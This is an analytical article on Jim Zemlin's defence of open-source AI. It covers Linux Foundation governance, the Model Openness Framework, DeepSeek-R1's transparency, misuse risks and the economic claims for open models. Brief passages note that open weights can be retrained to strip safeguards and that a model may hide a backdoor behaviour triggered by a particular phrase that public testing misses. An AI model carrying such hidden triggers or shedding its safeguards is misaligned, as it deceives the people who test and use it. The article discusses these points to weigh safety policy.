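# Jim Zemlin's Defense of Open-Source AI Against Restrictive Regulation

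## Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation and neutral governance

Jim Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, a US nonprofit that looks after Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and many other software projects that competing companies build together. He argues that AI should also be developed in the open, because openness makes it easier to trust and cheaper to use, and that attempts to restrict it will fail. His argument matters for law as well as engineering because California, the European Union and the US government have each had to decide how to treat AI models that anyone can download. The Linux Foundation has a stake in the debate because it earns its income by hosting open technology.

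Zemlin was previously executive director of the Free Standards Group, a San Francisco consortium that wrote common specifications for Linux so that a program built for one version of the system would run on another. In January 2007 the group agreed to merge with Open Source Development Labs, an Oregon consortium that employed Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. Zemlin led the merged body, which was named the Linux Foundation. Its executive staff came largely from his old group, according to Stoughton (2007) in *Liaison Report*. Galli (2007) reported in *OSDL, FSG Merge to Create Linux Foundation* that its purpose was to help open-source products compete with proprietary platforms such as Microsoft Windows. Big companies funded it from the start. PC Perspective's *New Linux Foundation Launches* (2007) lists the founding platinum members as Fujitsu, Hitachi, HP, IBM, Intel, NEC, Novell and Oracle.

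Zemlin told Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, that the new foundation would be "vendor-neutral" and "capable of responding to competitors' attacks and FUD". (FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, is industry slang for scare marketing.) The foundation was meant to stay neutral among its members but take their side against outsiders, and it still does both.

He has led it ever since, though his title varies. He signed the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) as executive director, and the Linux Foundation (2026) also called him that when it announced that Google had renewed its membership. The slides for his 2026 keynote list him as CEO on the first page and as executive director a few pages later. Journalists tend to call him CEO. "Executive director" is the safer choice because it is the title he signs with.

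### What "open" means for software and for models

Open-source software has source code that anyone may use, study, change and share under a standard license. A company can alter Linux and sell the result without asking permission.

AI models fit this definition awkwardly because they consist of both code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, have weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code. A fully open model comes with its weights, code, documentation and training data, all under open licenses. Users of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can access it only through the developer's service and don't get the weights.

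People in the industry often say "open source" for all of these except the last. Zemlin does too, though he knows the difference. In his keynote slides from *Sometimes you eat the bear. Sometimes the bear eats you*, Zemlin (2026) marked the model layer of AI as "open" and then added that "open weights without open data is half a movement".

### How neutral governance works

Suppose a chipmaker wants a popular piece of software to run well on its processors, but a rival owns that software. The chipmaker would assign five engineers to the job, or none, rather than fifty, because next year the owner might change the license, favor its own chips, or ignore the patches. The worry is realistic. In 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, dropped its open-source license, and outside contributors continued developing the last open version as Valkey at the Linux Foundation.

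Neutral governance means holding a project's trademark and other shared assets in a nonprofit so that no single company controls the project. At the end of 2023, Zemlin said on Intel's podcast InTechnology that when several parties co-own the assets through a neutral body, competitors can trust that the license won't change and that no rival will suddenly take away what they rely on. He thinks this trust makes large joint investment possible.

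The trademark matters because anyone may copy open-source code, and users rely on the name to tell which copy is the real one. A company that owns the name can decide which version counts as standard, even when it cannot stop people from using the code.

Two bodies then split the decisions. A governing board, mostly people from the companies that pay, typically handles the budget, marketing, membership and legal matters. A technical steering committee of engineers who work on the project decides what code goes in, the direction of the design and when a release is ready. Under the usual arrangement, a seat on the board gives a company a say over money, but its patches still have to pass the engineers' review. Melissa Evers, an Intel vice president who co-hosted the InTechnology interview and sat on the Linux Foundation's board, called governance "super not sexy" but essential, because the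 early open communities had been so fractious without it.

Companies that contribute to open-source software benefit mostly by spending less on things their customers don't choose them for. Zemlin gave the example of Intel, which finds a bug in Linux while testing a new chip and contributes the fix, improving both its own product and everyone else's copy of Linux. He limited the claim to "infrastructure software", which is sensible because few companies would share the part of the product that wins them customers. For an AI developer, that part may well be the model.

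PyTorch is Zemlin's most frequent example from AI. Most researchers and companies use this software library, which began at Meta, to build and train their models. In September 2022 Meta transferred it to a new PyTorch Foundation inside the Linux Foundation, whose first governing board had seats for AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. The code had been open source for years, so the transfer gave nobody new rights to use it, but it changed who controlled the name and the shared budget. The same engineers continued to maintain PyTorch, many of them still employed by Meta.

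Zemlin lists eight families of AI chips that have "a path" through PyTorch, from Nvidia's and AMD's to Google's, Apple's and Huawei's, and says vendor neutrality is exactly the reason. This overstates the effect of neutrality. Google's and AMD's chips could already run PyTorch before 2022, when Meta still controlled it, and it was already researchers' favorite. A chipmaker has to support the tool its customers use, whoever owns the trademark. Better evidence for neutrality came in 2025, when the PyTorch Foundation became an umbrella for several projects and took in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for training very large models, and vLLM, a program from Berkeley for running them efficiently. Microsoft would have had less reason to place DeepSpeed in a body that belonged to Meta.

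### The foundation's other AI bodies

LF AI & Data is the older and more general home for AI tools. It started in 2018 as the LF Deep Learning Foundation, with AT&T, Baidu, Huawei, Nokia and Tencent among its founders, and took its present name in 2020. Its Generative AI Commons, started in 2023, works on open generative AI and produced the Model Openness Framework, which grades models by how much of them their developers have released. By the Linux Foundation's count for 2025, LF AI & Data and the PyTorch Foundation together had 66 projects and more than 100 members.

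The newer bodies deal with agents, AI systems that use tools and other software to carry out multi-step tasks. Google created the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, a common language that lets agents from different companies hand work to one another. It contributed the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 with the backing of over 100 organizations.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) launched on December 9, 2025, with three founding projects. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Block, a payments company, gave goose, an open-source agent. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a text file format for giving coding agents project-specific instructions. The three companies had approached the Linux Foundation without knowing of each other's talks, according to Latent Space's *One Year of MCP*, an interview with Zemlin and engineers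 from all three. Zemlin said in the interview that in 22 years he had never seen so much interest on a first day.

The foundation has grown quickly since then. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organizations. Recent members include the Gates Foundation, Royal Bank of Canada and the US standards agency NIST. The same day, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, bringing its total to ten, up from three less than a year earlier. That total slightly overstates the growth, because two of the seven additions, A2A and a routing tool called agentgateway, moved from elsewhere in the Linux Foundation, where they had been since 2025.

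At the launch of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), Zemlin said that its projects could now grow with the "transparency and stability that only open governance provides". In the keynote he went further, saying that every layer of the software that agents need should have a neutrally governed open standard or implementation, and that the AAIF will be the home for it, as an earlier Linux Foundation body became the home for cloud software. He fears that otherwise each company's agents will be unable to work with anyone else's.

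The history of MCP supports only part of this. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all adopted the protocol while Anthropic alone owned it, so neutral governance cannot explain why it spread. It may explain why the protocol stays common property. An owner's power to change a protocol's terms becomes valuable once a whole industry depends on it, which is when Anthropic gave that power up. Alibaba's head of development infrastructure gave a similar reason for contributing a project in October, telling the Agentic AI Foundation that the company did not want a single firm to define the project's future. These statements come from press releases, but the donors did give up control of their projects.

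An open protocol also doesn't make the products that use it open source. Manik Surtani, now the AAIF's chief technology officer, gave this as the reason for donating goose, according to WorkOS, a software company and AAIF member. He said Claude and ChatGPT both support MCP but neither is open source, so developers who wanted to experiment with the protocol needed a program they could take apart.

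### Who pays, and what they get

The Linux Foundation is a trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, not a charity, and exists to advance its members' common business interests. It forecast revenue of $311 million for 2025, including $133 million (43%) from membership dues and donations and $84 million from services to projects. Most of the rest was to come from events and training. It expected to spend $285 million, about 3% of it on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

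Top-level membership in the Linux Foundation comes with a board seat. When Google renewed as a Platinum member, the foundation described a Google manager's seat on its board as a feature of the membership. Of the 23 board members in the 2025 report, 18 are listed with a company, including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Intel and Huawei. The AAIF has its own membership tiers. According to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*, a Gold membership cost $200,000 at the launch and a Silver one $10,000, while approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies join free. At those prices, the 18 Gold members paid a total of $3.6 million and the 23 Silver members $230,000. Zemlin lists the members in the Platinum tier, above Gold, as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

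Companies outside the foundation can use the technology on the same terms as members such as Google. Members get no direct vote on the code, but they can influence it by employing the people who write it. David Soria Parra, the lead maintainer of MCP, still worked at Anthropic in October 2026, ten months after the company had given the protocol away. This isn't improper, since somebody has to pay maintainers and the person who designed a protocol usually knows it best. Nithya Ruff, who chairs the Linux Foundation's board, wrote in the 2025 report that among contributors "it's the enterprises that carry the most water". But in practice, a small company with a complaint about MCP is still dealing with an Anthropic engineer.

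The claim of neutrality is fairly convincing where rival companies are concerned. Meta cannot take PyTorch back, and a board that includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft is unlikely to do any one of them a large favor at the others' expense. The claim is much less convincing for everyone else, because nothing in the structure counters interests that the members share and the public does not, such as lighter regulation.

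Not all the members have a financial reason to favor open models, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed ones. They share with Meta and Alibaba an interest in common protocols and tools, and Zemlin could have satisfied his funders by promoting only those. But in the InTechnology interview he went further, accusing incumbent companies of using vague talk of distant disasters to keep everything closed. He also cited the November 2023 boardroom crisis at OpenAI, which now has a seat on his board, as an example of poor governance.

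Zemlin's own organization has a plain stake in open AI, because the more AI companies develop in the open, the more projects it can host and the more dues-paying members it can attract. It also produces some of the evidence for its side. In January 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the fourth report in a series on AI's economic and social impact, published with Meta, which has released its own open-weight models. Zemlin's keynote also included an estimate of what companies could save with open models, which came from Frank Nagle, an MIT economist who is also the foundation's chief economist. These figures may be right, but they need checking against work by people with less at stake.

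Zemlin has acknowledged his own interest in neutral governance. While explaining to InTechnology why shared assets should sit in a neutral nonprofit, he said "I'm sort of talking my own book here", a phrase from finance for recommending what you already own. The admission covered only neutral nonprofits, which are the service he sells. He has no comparable product in open models. In his letter for the 2025 report, he praised what others call the PARK stack, for PyTorch, AI models, Ray (a tool for spreading work over many computers) and Kubernetes (which manages software across data centers). The foundation hosts all of these except the models, and Zemlin conceded that there had so far been no "Linux" among open models to compete with the large proprietary systems.

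## The argument that open AI is safer and more trustworthy

Zemlin's case for opening AI models, and not only the tools around them, starts with trust. He made it to InTechnology in December 2023 and again in May 2024 at AI Governance Day in Geneva, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, organized. Digital Watch's *To share or not to share* (2024) includes a machine-made transcript of his panel. What he said on the two occasions amounts to four claims:

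1. If a model is open, people outside the company that built it can inspect it.
2. Inspection reveals flaws and biases, and shows where the training data came from.
3. These benefits outweigh the harm that people can do with an open model.
4. Warnings of a distant catastrophe are vague, and they serve incumbent companies that want AI closed.

Zemlin mostly assumes that the benefits outweigh the harm. When the moderator in Geneva asked how the open-source community could address security and misuse, he began with market consolidation and Nvidia's control of the programming interface for its chips. He then turned to open-source tools that trace the origin of images and detect bias. Those tools are useful, but they don't address the risk that someone will download a model to do harm.

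### How much of a model has to be open

Zemlin told the panel that he could clearly define open-source software, but that nobody had a good definition of an open large language model. He offered the Linux Foundation's framework as a start. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. To reach a class, a developer has to publish every component it requires, nearly always under an open license. White and Haddad both worked at the foundation. The right-hand column below draws on slides from the Generative AI Commons, the foundation's group behind the framework.

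| Class | What the developer must publish | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, a model card (uses, limits and risks) and a data card (a summary of the training data) | Run, modify and share the model, or build a product on it |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data | Study the training process and check benchmark claims |
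| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared it, and weights saved during training | Audit the model from end to end and train a similar one |

Training data in Class I may carry any license or none, but it is the only exception to the licensing rule. A model whose license forbids particular uses gets no class at all, which is why White and colleagues don't count BLOOM, a well-documented research model, as open. Arnaud Le Hors of IBM, who also co-wrote the framework, gave the example of a license that rules out military use, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *MOT*. The framework therefore measures how free and complete a release is, not how safe it is, and a developer who tries to forbid harmful uses does worse on it.

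### What outsiders can learn from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that unsettled technology investors in January 2025, is a good test because many people call it open source. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* reports that DeepSeek published the weights of both R1 and its base model, described the architecture in some detail, and wrote a paper on its training techniques. It did not publish the training data or the training code, and its model card omits biases, risks and limitations.

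The missing data rules out Class I, and the missing code rules out Class II. Class III depends on the data card, which DeepSeek didn't provide. For the base model's training text, it disclosed only the size (14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words), the languages (Chinese and English), and a general description of the sources and filtering. On a strict reading, R1 therefore doesn't qualify for any class, but the foundation's own online rating tool put it in Class III, according to Why Try AI's *Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?*. The framework lets developers combine some documents, so a lenient assessor might accept a few lines elsewhere as the card. But a data card should help people spot biases in the data, and DeepSeek disclosed too little for that.

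Still, the release allows a good deal of inspection. Anyone with enough hardware can use thousands of questions to test an unchanging copy of R1 for political bias or insecure code. They can also record the model's internal activity as it answers, compare the model with its base model to see what later training did, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Users of a closed model can usually only ask it questions, and the developer may change the model between tests.

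DeepSeek has said that it trained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of that training, though some of the web pages contained many OpenAI-generated answers. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes this account, but outsiders can't confirm it without the data. They also can't tell whose books DeepSeek used, or whether the training text already included the benchmark questions that made R1 famous. Stanford's researchers gave DeepSeek 4 points out of 15 for disclosing how it acquired and processed data. Zemlin had told InTechnology that openness would show what data went into a model and who owned it, but R1's release has not shown either.

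### Why weights are harder to inspect than code

The comparison with Linux is also weak because people can't read a model's weights as they read source code, and better documentation wouldn't change that. Programmers write source code for other programmers to read, and can usually trace a fault to particular lines. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logins on a test machine were slightly slow, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ, a compression tool that many versions of Linux include. White and colleagues cite the discovery as a good example of an open community catching a threat. R1 has 671 billion weights, and no person wrote any of them. An outsider might notice that the model behaves oddly in some situation, but couldn't look up the line responsible or see who added it.

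Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who work on the European index, concluded that R1 was too closed for serious auditing, and that nobody can meaningfully inspect weights without the data and code. This is a little overstated, since the experiments above can expose real faults. But tests find only the faults they happen to trigger, so a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular phrase could go undetected through years of public testing. Blankvoort and Dingemanse's standard for openness is OLMo, a model that the nonprofit Ai2 publishes with its data and code. Zemlin's first two claims are much stronger for OLMo than for the models most people download.

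Releasing weights doesn't reliably make a company more forthcoming in other ways. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. Its co-authors include Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist whom Zemlin had credited with explaining the benefits of openness well. Developers of open models scored higher on average, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more influence, averaged 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose flagship models are closed, averaged about 40, a figure calculated from the group averages.

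The index measures what companies disclose, not what researchers can discover by experiment, so it understates how much outsiders can learn about models such as Llama and Qwen. But the companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently the most transparent, which suggests that documentation depends less on releasing weights than on who the customers are.

### Zemlin's complaint about training data

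Zemlin accepts partial openness. In Geneva he praised Llama 3, whose training data Meta had not released, and in 2025 he defended open weights as good but incomplete. By his 2026 keynote at the Open Source Summit in Minneapolis, he was less patient, and described data as the most important layer of AI and the only one still closed. (The slides are dated June, but Brockmeier's report on the summit appeared on May 27, so Zemlin almost certainly spoke in May.)

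He blamed copyright lawsuits, websites that block AI companies' crawlers or charge them, and governments that treat data as a strategic asset. His remedy is an international consortium to acquire and share data. He put the cost of licensing the major publishers' entire output at roughly $1 billion to $3 billion, less than 1% of the $700 billion he gave for US data center spending in 2026. The foundation already offers a standard license for sharing data, and it hosts Overture Maps, through which Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom pool map data.

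Maps are an easy case because those companies all need the same facts about the same roads, but books and newspapers are harder. A license to train a model on a novel doesn't include the right to republish it, so a consortium could pay the publishers and still be unable to show the text to an outside auditor. It might publish a list of the works it had licensed, which would at least tell people what went into the model.

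His reasons have shifted too. In 2023 he wanted to know where data came from so that society could trust the models. The 2026 slides are mostly about competition, with data as the "moat" that protects the leading companies. A consortium that shared data only among its members would help with competition but do little for society's trust in the models.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe serve incumbents

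Zemlin told InTechnology that the foundation did not believe the "vague, sort of unspecific" arguments of incumbent companies that something terrible might happen in 20 years. In Geneva he focused on immediate problems rather than "a theoretical AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual work). In one of his 2026 slides, he told the audience to forget the AGI debate because AI is already transforming work. When InTechnology asked him and fellow guest Melissa Evers directly about AGI, she said it was a while away and he talked about healthcare. On these occasions he declined to discuss the possibility of catastrophe rather than arguing that it was unlikely.

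Some of his suspicion is reasonable. A warning with no mechanism or date is hard to test or to base a law on. A company that sells access to a technology while calling it too dangerous for anyone else to hold deserves close questioning. But a company can profit from a warning that is true, so its motive is a reason to check the evidence. Claims by a foundation that earns its income from open projects should be checked for the same reason.

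Many of the people who give these warnings aren't incumbents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke at the same event in Geneva. ITU's *AI Governance Day* (2024) quotes him as saying that "it does feel as if we're in a race" between learning to control AI and learning to build AGI. He wanted AI to face something like the certification that aircraft need before sale. Zemlin told the audience he was a "huge fan" of Russell, then used the same aviation comparison to argue for leaving open-source developers alone.

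Isabella Hampton, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, responded to Zemlin's opening remarks on the panel. She agreed that open source had so far been effective at making AI transparent and competitive. But she called it a means to an end, and said that methods for managing risk were immature compared with the investment in more capable systems. She wanted developers to evaluate a model's abilities and likely effects before deciding whether to open it. For models that proved too risky to open, she suggested looking for other ways to prevent concentration of power, and giving safety researchers computing power and data through a public program.

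Zemlin treats openness as the default, while Hampton thinks developers should have to justify opening each model. Meta was then the best-known American defender of open models, but the position of its representative, Melinda Claybaugh, was closer to Hampton's than one might expect. She said Meta could not promise to open everything in the future, and suggested that a developer might release a model to researchers first and to everyone else after more testing.

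The best reply on Zemlin's behalf is that outside safety researchers need access to model weights. They cannot study a model's internal activity, or measure how quickly retraining removes its safeguards, through a chat window. Relying on developers is also risky. Wan and colleagues found that companies often explain little about how they test their models, and that only some let outsiders assess a model before its release. This is a strong argument for having capable open models to study, but a weaker one for opening every frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time). A developer could instead give researchers access to the weights under controlled conditions, although it would then choose who examines its model.

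### Attackers with open models

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. White and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper on the framework, and also that the developer can't monitor how people use the model, but they cite a review that concluded the benefits of openness outweigh the risks. Ordinary open-source software can't be recalled either, but this is manageable because people who run a faulty program want the fix. A bank will patch a Linux flaw that exposes it to thieves, whereas someone who uses an old model to write malicious software has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

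Zemlin answered in Geneva that the burden of regulation should fall "downstream", on those who put open-source software to use. He pointed out that air traffic control runs on open-source software, yet the airline industry carries the legal duties. The ITU report reverses his position by quoting him as wanting the burden on "those who are most equipped to handle it Upstream". An editor apparently attached the first word of his next sentence to this one. His actual proposal would work for hospitals and banks, which regulators can find, but it would do much less about an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model.

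By 2026 Zemlin was worried about such people himself. In the keynote he said that attackers were winning for now, and he listed frontier AI, "directly or via open-weight", among their advantages. He cited the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it repairs, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. Attacks now begin, on average, a week before the patch is released. Open-weight models can't explain the whole decline, since the figure had already dropped to 32 days by 2022, before such models were much use for hacking. Zemlin also gave the example of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainers stopped paying rewards for bug reports because AI-generated reports, many of them false, had swamped them.

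Zemlin also said in the keynote that low-skilled criminal groups such as FunkSec had used AI-generated tools to become, briefly, the world's most prolific users of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. His slides don't identify the models used to make those tools, so the example doesn't show how much open weights contributed. If attackers can also get frontier AI "directly", as he says, keeping a model closed doesn't stop every criminal from using it. Ransomware is far from a catastrophe, but it is a specific harm that people are suffering now, which is the kind of problem Zemlin says he wants to work on.

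Zemlin proposes giving defenders better AI. In 2023 he told InTechnology about a contest that the US defense research agency DARPA was running with the foundation's security group to build AI tools for finding software flaws. According to his 2026 slides, the seven finalist teams found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code within four hours in August 2025, at an average of $152 each. The organizers had planted all 54, but the teams also found and disclosed 18 real flaws, which is good evidence that AI can help defenders cheaply.

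### Relying on a closed model for defense

The most powerful tool Zemlin discussed in the keynote was a closed model, Anthropic's new Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organizations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software first. The program, Project Glasswing, began with more than 50 organizations, including the Linux Foundation. Zemlin said Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups. He also said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. He took these figures from Anthropic, which had an interest in making its model look powerful.

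Taking part in Glasswing doesn't make Zemlin a hypocrite. The software being repaired is open source, everyone gets the fixes, and it would be odd for volunteers to refuse a good tool because they can't download it. Open-source security teams have also long practiced temporary secrecy. Linux developers, for example, normally keep a serious flaw quiet until a patch is ready. Glasswing extended that practice to a tool for finding flaws. In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

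But defenders had those two months only because Anthropic kept the weights private. If Anthropic had published them in April, attackers would have had the model on the same day. By joining, the foundation accepted that one model was safer closed, at least for a while. That position is hard to reconcile with Zemlin's remark to InTechnology that openness is "always the right thing to do", and is much closer to the case-by-case judgment that Hampton recommended in Geneva.

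The arrangement also lets a single company decide who may use the tool and on what terms, which is the problem neutral governance is meant to solve. Zemlin asked in the keynote for access to be extended to maintainers, governments and the many small projects that everyone depends on, but the decision is Anthropic's. He also counts open models among the defenders' resources. Those need nobody's permission, but they trail the best closed models by some months, and attackers can download them too.

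## The argument that open AI is cheaper and cannot be stopped

Zemlin often combines the economic claim that open AI makes intelligence cheap and spreads the gains widely with the claim that restricting it won't work. SiliconANGLE's *As enterprises adopt AI, open-source leaders worry about regulatory and proprietary issues* (2023) quotes him telling a foundation conference that calls for restricting open AI are "futile at best". The two claims need different evidence, because either could be true without the other. A government might, for example, manage to restrict something cheap and useful.

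He made both claims at length in two posts about DeepSeek-R1 that the Linux Foundation published in February 2025.

### What Zemlin took from DeepSeek

Zemlin (2025), in *DeepSeek Proves It*, argued that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 model for "pennies on the dollar" without a major algorithmic breakthrough. It had combined known techniques cleverly, as Docker did in 2013 when it repackaged existing Linux features and changed how companies run software. DeepSeek then published a paper describing the process so that others could repeat it. Zemlin wrote that the cost of reasoning had fallen fiftyfold, "if DeepSeek's postings are accurate".

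DeepSeek had also improved other companies' models and released the results. It used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. DeepSeek trained small Llama and Qwen models on the reasoning R1 wrote out for a large set of problems. Some observers called this free riding on Meta and Alibaba. Zemlin replied that building on earlier work is expected in open source, which is a fair answer where the owners had allowed it. He didn't address the more serious accusation that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's closed models without permission. Distillation requires only a model's answers, so anyone with an account can attempt it on a closed model until the developer notices.

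Investors feared that cheaper models would mean fewer chip sales. Zemlin compared AI to electricity, arguing that if the price falls, people find more uses for it and total demand rises. He has been right so far. By his 2026 keynote, the five largest data center builders were increasing their capital spending by 60% a year.

He also concluded that governments could not control any of this. He wrote that open technology in the hands of a community is "like rain" and that you "can't pause or stop it". He ended by predicting that another company or laboratory would have a similar model, built with the same method, "in the next few weeks".

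The prediction held up well. In early March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about a twentieth the size of R1 and also trained by reinforcement learning, and reported scores close to R1's. But Alibaba is one of the world's richest AI developers, and it was following a method that DeepSeek had published. Its success shows that nobody can take back a published method, but not how fast an unpublished one would spread.

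### The studies behind the economic claim

At a conference in August 2025, Zemlin cited $9 trillion as the value that companies "take for granted" when they use open-source software, according to InfoQ's *Zemlin at Open Source Summit EU*. The figure comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou that the Linux Foundation sponsored. They estimated that writing all the widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion, but that if every company had to write its own copy of each package it used, the total would be $8.8 trillion. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives their range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

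Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objected that without free software, companies wouldn't each write their own, because somebody would write it once and sell it. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated the value that way in an appendix and got $177 million. Whitacre, who then worked at the software company Sentry, thought this approach more realistic. But $177 million is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the software once, so a seller who could earn no more than that would never start. The two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of about 50,000, which suggests that neither measures the value very well. Both also concern ordinary software as it stood in 2020, so we can learn little from them about AI models.

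The Linux Foundation's 2025 study, *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, does deal with AI directly. Nagle (2025), in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, described it as a project Meta commissioned to bring together existing academic, industry and open-source research. It is therefore a review of earlier work rather than a new measurement, and Meta had an obvious interest in the result.

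In his 2023 talk, Zemlin also cited the foundation's own survey, in which 41% of respondents preferred open-source generative AI, only 9% preferred proprietary products, and 95% wanted neutral governance. SiliconANGLE did not report who the respondents were. If the foundation recruited them from its own members and followers, they were likely to favor open source already. Customers' spending is better evidence, and it suggests that they prefer proprietary products.

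### How Nagle and Yue reached $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. It handles just under 1% of the market. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and took about 96% of the revenue. Yet open models cost about a sixth as much on average, and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. Nagle and Yue wanted to know how much money customers would save if they chose on price and benchmark scores alone. They calculated it like this:

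1. For each week of the summer and each closed model, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less.
2. Where they found one, they moved all of the closed model's usage to it and multiplied the tokens by the difference in price. Users of closed models with no such rival stayed where they were.
3. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing between several suitable open models. The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%.
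4. They applied the median to an estimate of the whole market for 2025: 0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion.

The market estimate is shaky. Nagle and Yue extrapolated it from a figure of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year, which the investment firm Menlo Ventures had based on a survey of 150 companies. For the estimate to hold, spending would have had to triple in the second half. They still called the result conservative, because two other methods gave larger markets, $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. They also thought OpenRouter's users were more willing than most to try open models, in which case the saving elsewhere would be larger.

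The more important assumption is that an open model with a better score and a lower price can fully replace the closed one. A bank might also care about reliability, whom it can sue, and the cost of rewriting and retesting everything it built around the old model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and present the $24.8 billion as the implied value of everything that price and benchmarks leave out, whether customers have good reasons for their choice or just haven't noticed the alternatives. To the extent that their reasons are good, the saving doesn't exist. Zemlin's keynote slide calls the sum "unrealized" but lists it among the advantages of open models, as if companies could collect it by switching.

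Some of the saving doesn't require open models. Nagle and Yue point out that many customers could have switched to newer, cheaper closed models, such as those in Google's Gemini Flash Lite series. They also estimated that if open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model of equal ability, those users would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year. On this measure, open models were saving people at most about a twentieth of the amount on Zemlin's slide.

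That smaller figure leaves out some benefits, including what companies gain by customizing open models and the pressure that cheap rivals put on closed models' prices. Competition among sellers is a clear advantage of openness. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Customers have also moved toward open models since 2025. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that open-weight models had reached 69% of the tokens on OpenRouter by mid-2026, which suggests that habit and ignorance explained much of the earlier gap.

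But in the 2025 data, open models accounted for a fifth of the tokens and only 4% of the revenue. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that people still pay for those. The discount is also smaller at the top of the market. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, put the price of the best open model in September at 60% of the leading closed model's.

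Zemlin makes his most sweeping claim when he credits open software with the whole fall in the price of AI. In his slides, he cites a 280-fold drop in the cost per token over two years and writes that "The cost curve is open source's curve". Open programs such as vLLM do make models cheaper to run, but closed developers also compete with one another on price. The same 280-fold figure appears in Stanford's AI Index for 2025, where the cheap model at the end of the comparison is Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a closed model from Google.

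### How far open models trail

The claim that open AI cannot be stopped depends heavily on how quickly open developers can copy closed ones. Zemlin (2025), in *We Have No Moat*, put the delay at 24 hours. (The title comes from a leaked 2023 memo in which a Google engineer warned that open-source developers were overtaking the company.) His main example was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. A day after its release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released an open version, which Zemlin called "pretty close".

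Hugging Face had copied the software around the model, which controls how it searches and plans. The first version ran on OpenAI's own o1. Zemlin's other example was a Stanford team that had nearly matched o1 in mathematics with 1,000 worked examples, 26 minutes of training and $30. The team started with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and took its examples of reasoning from Google's Gemini. Zemlin acknowledged that the base model had cost far more. In both cases the copying was quick because another company had already trained an expensive model and let people use it.

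The delay for whole models was never close to a day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score on a combined index of benchmarks to the public release of each open model's weights. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on September 12, 2024.

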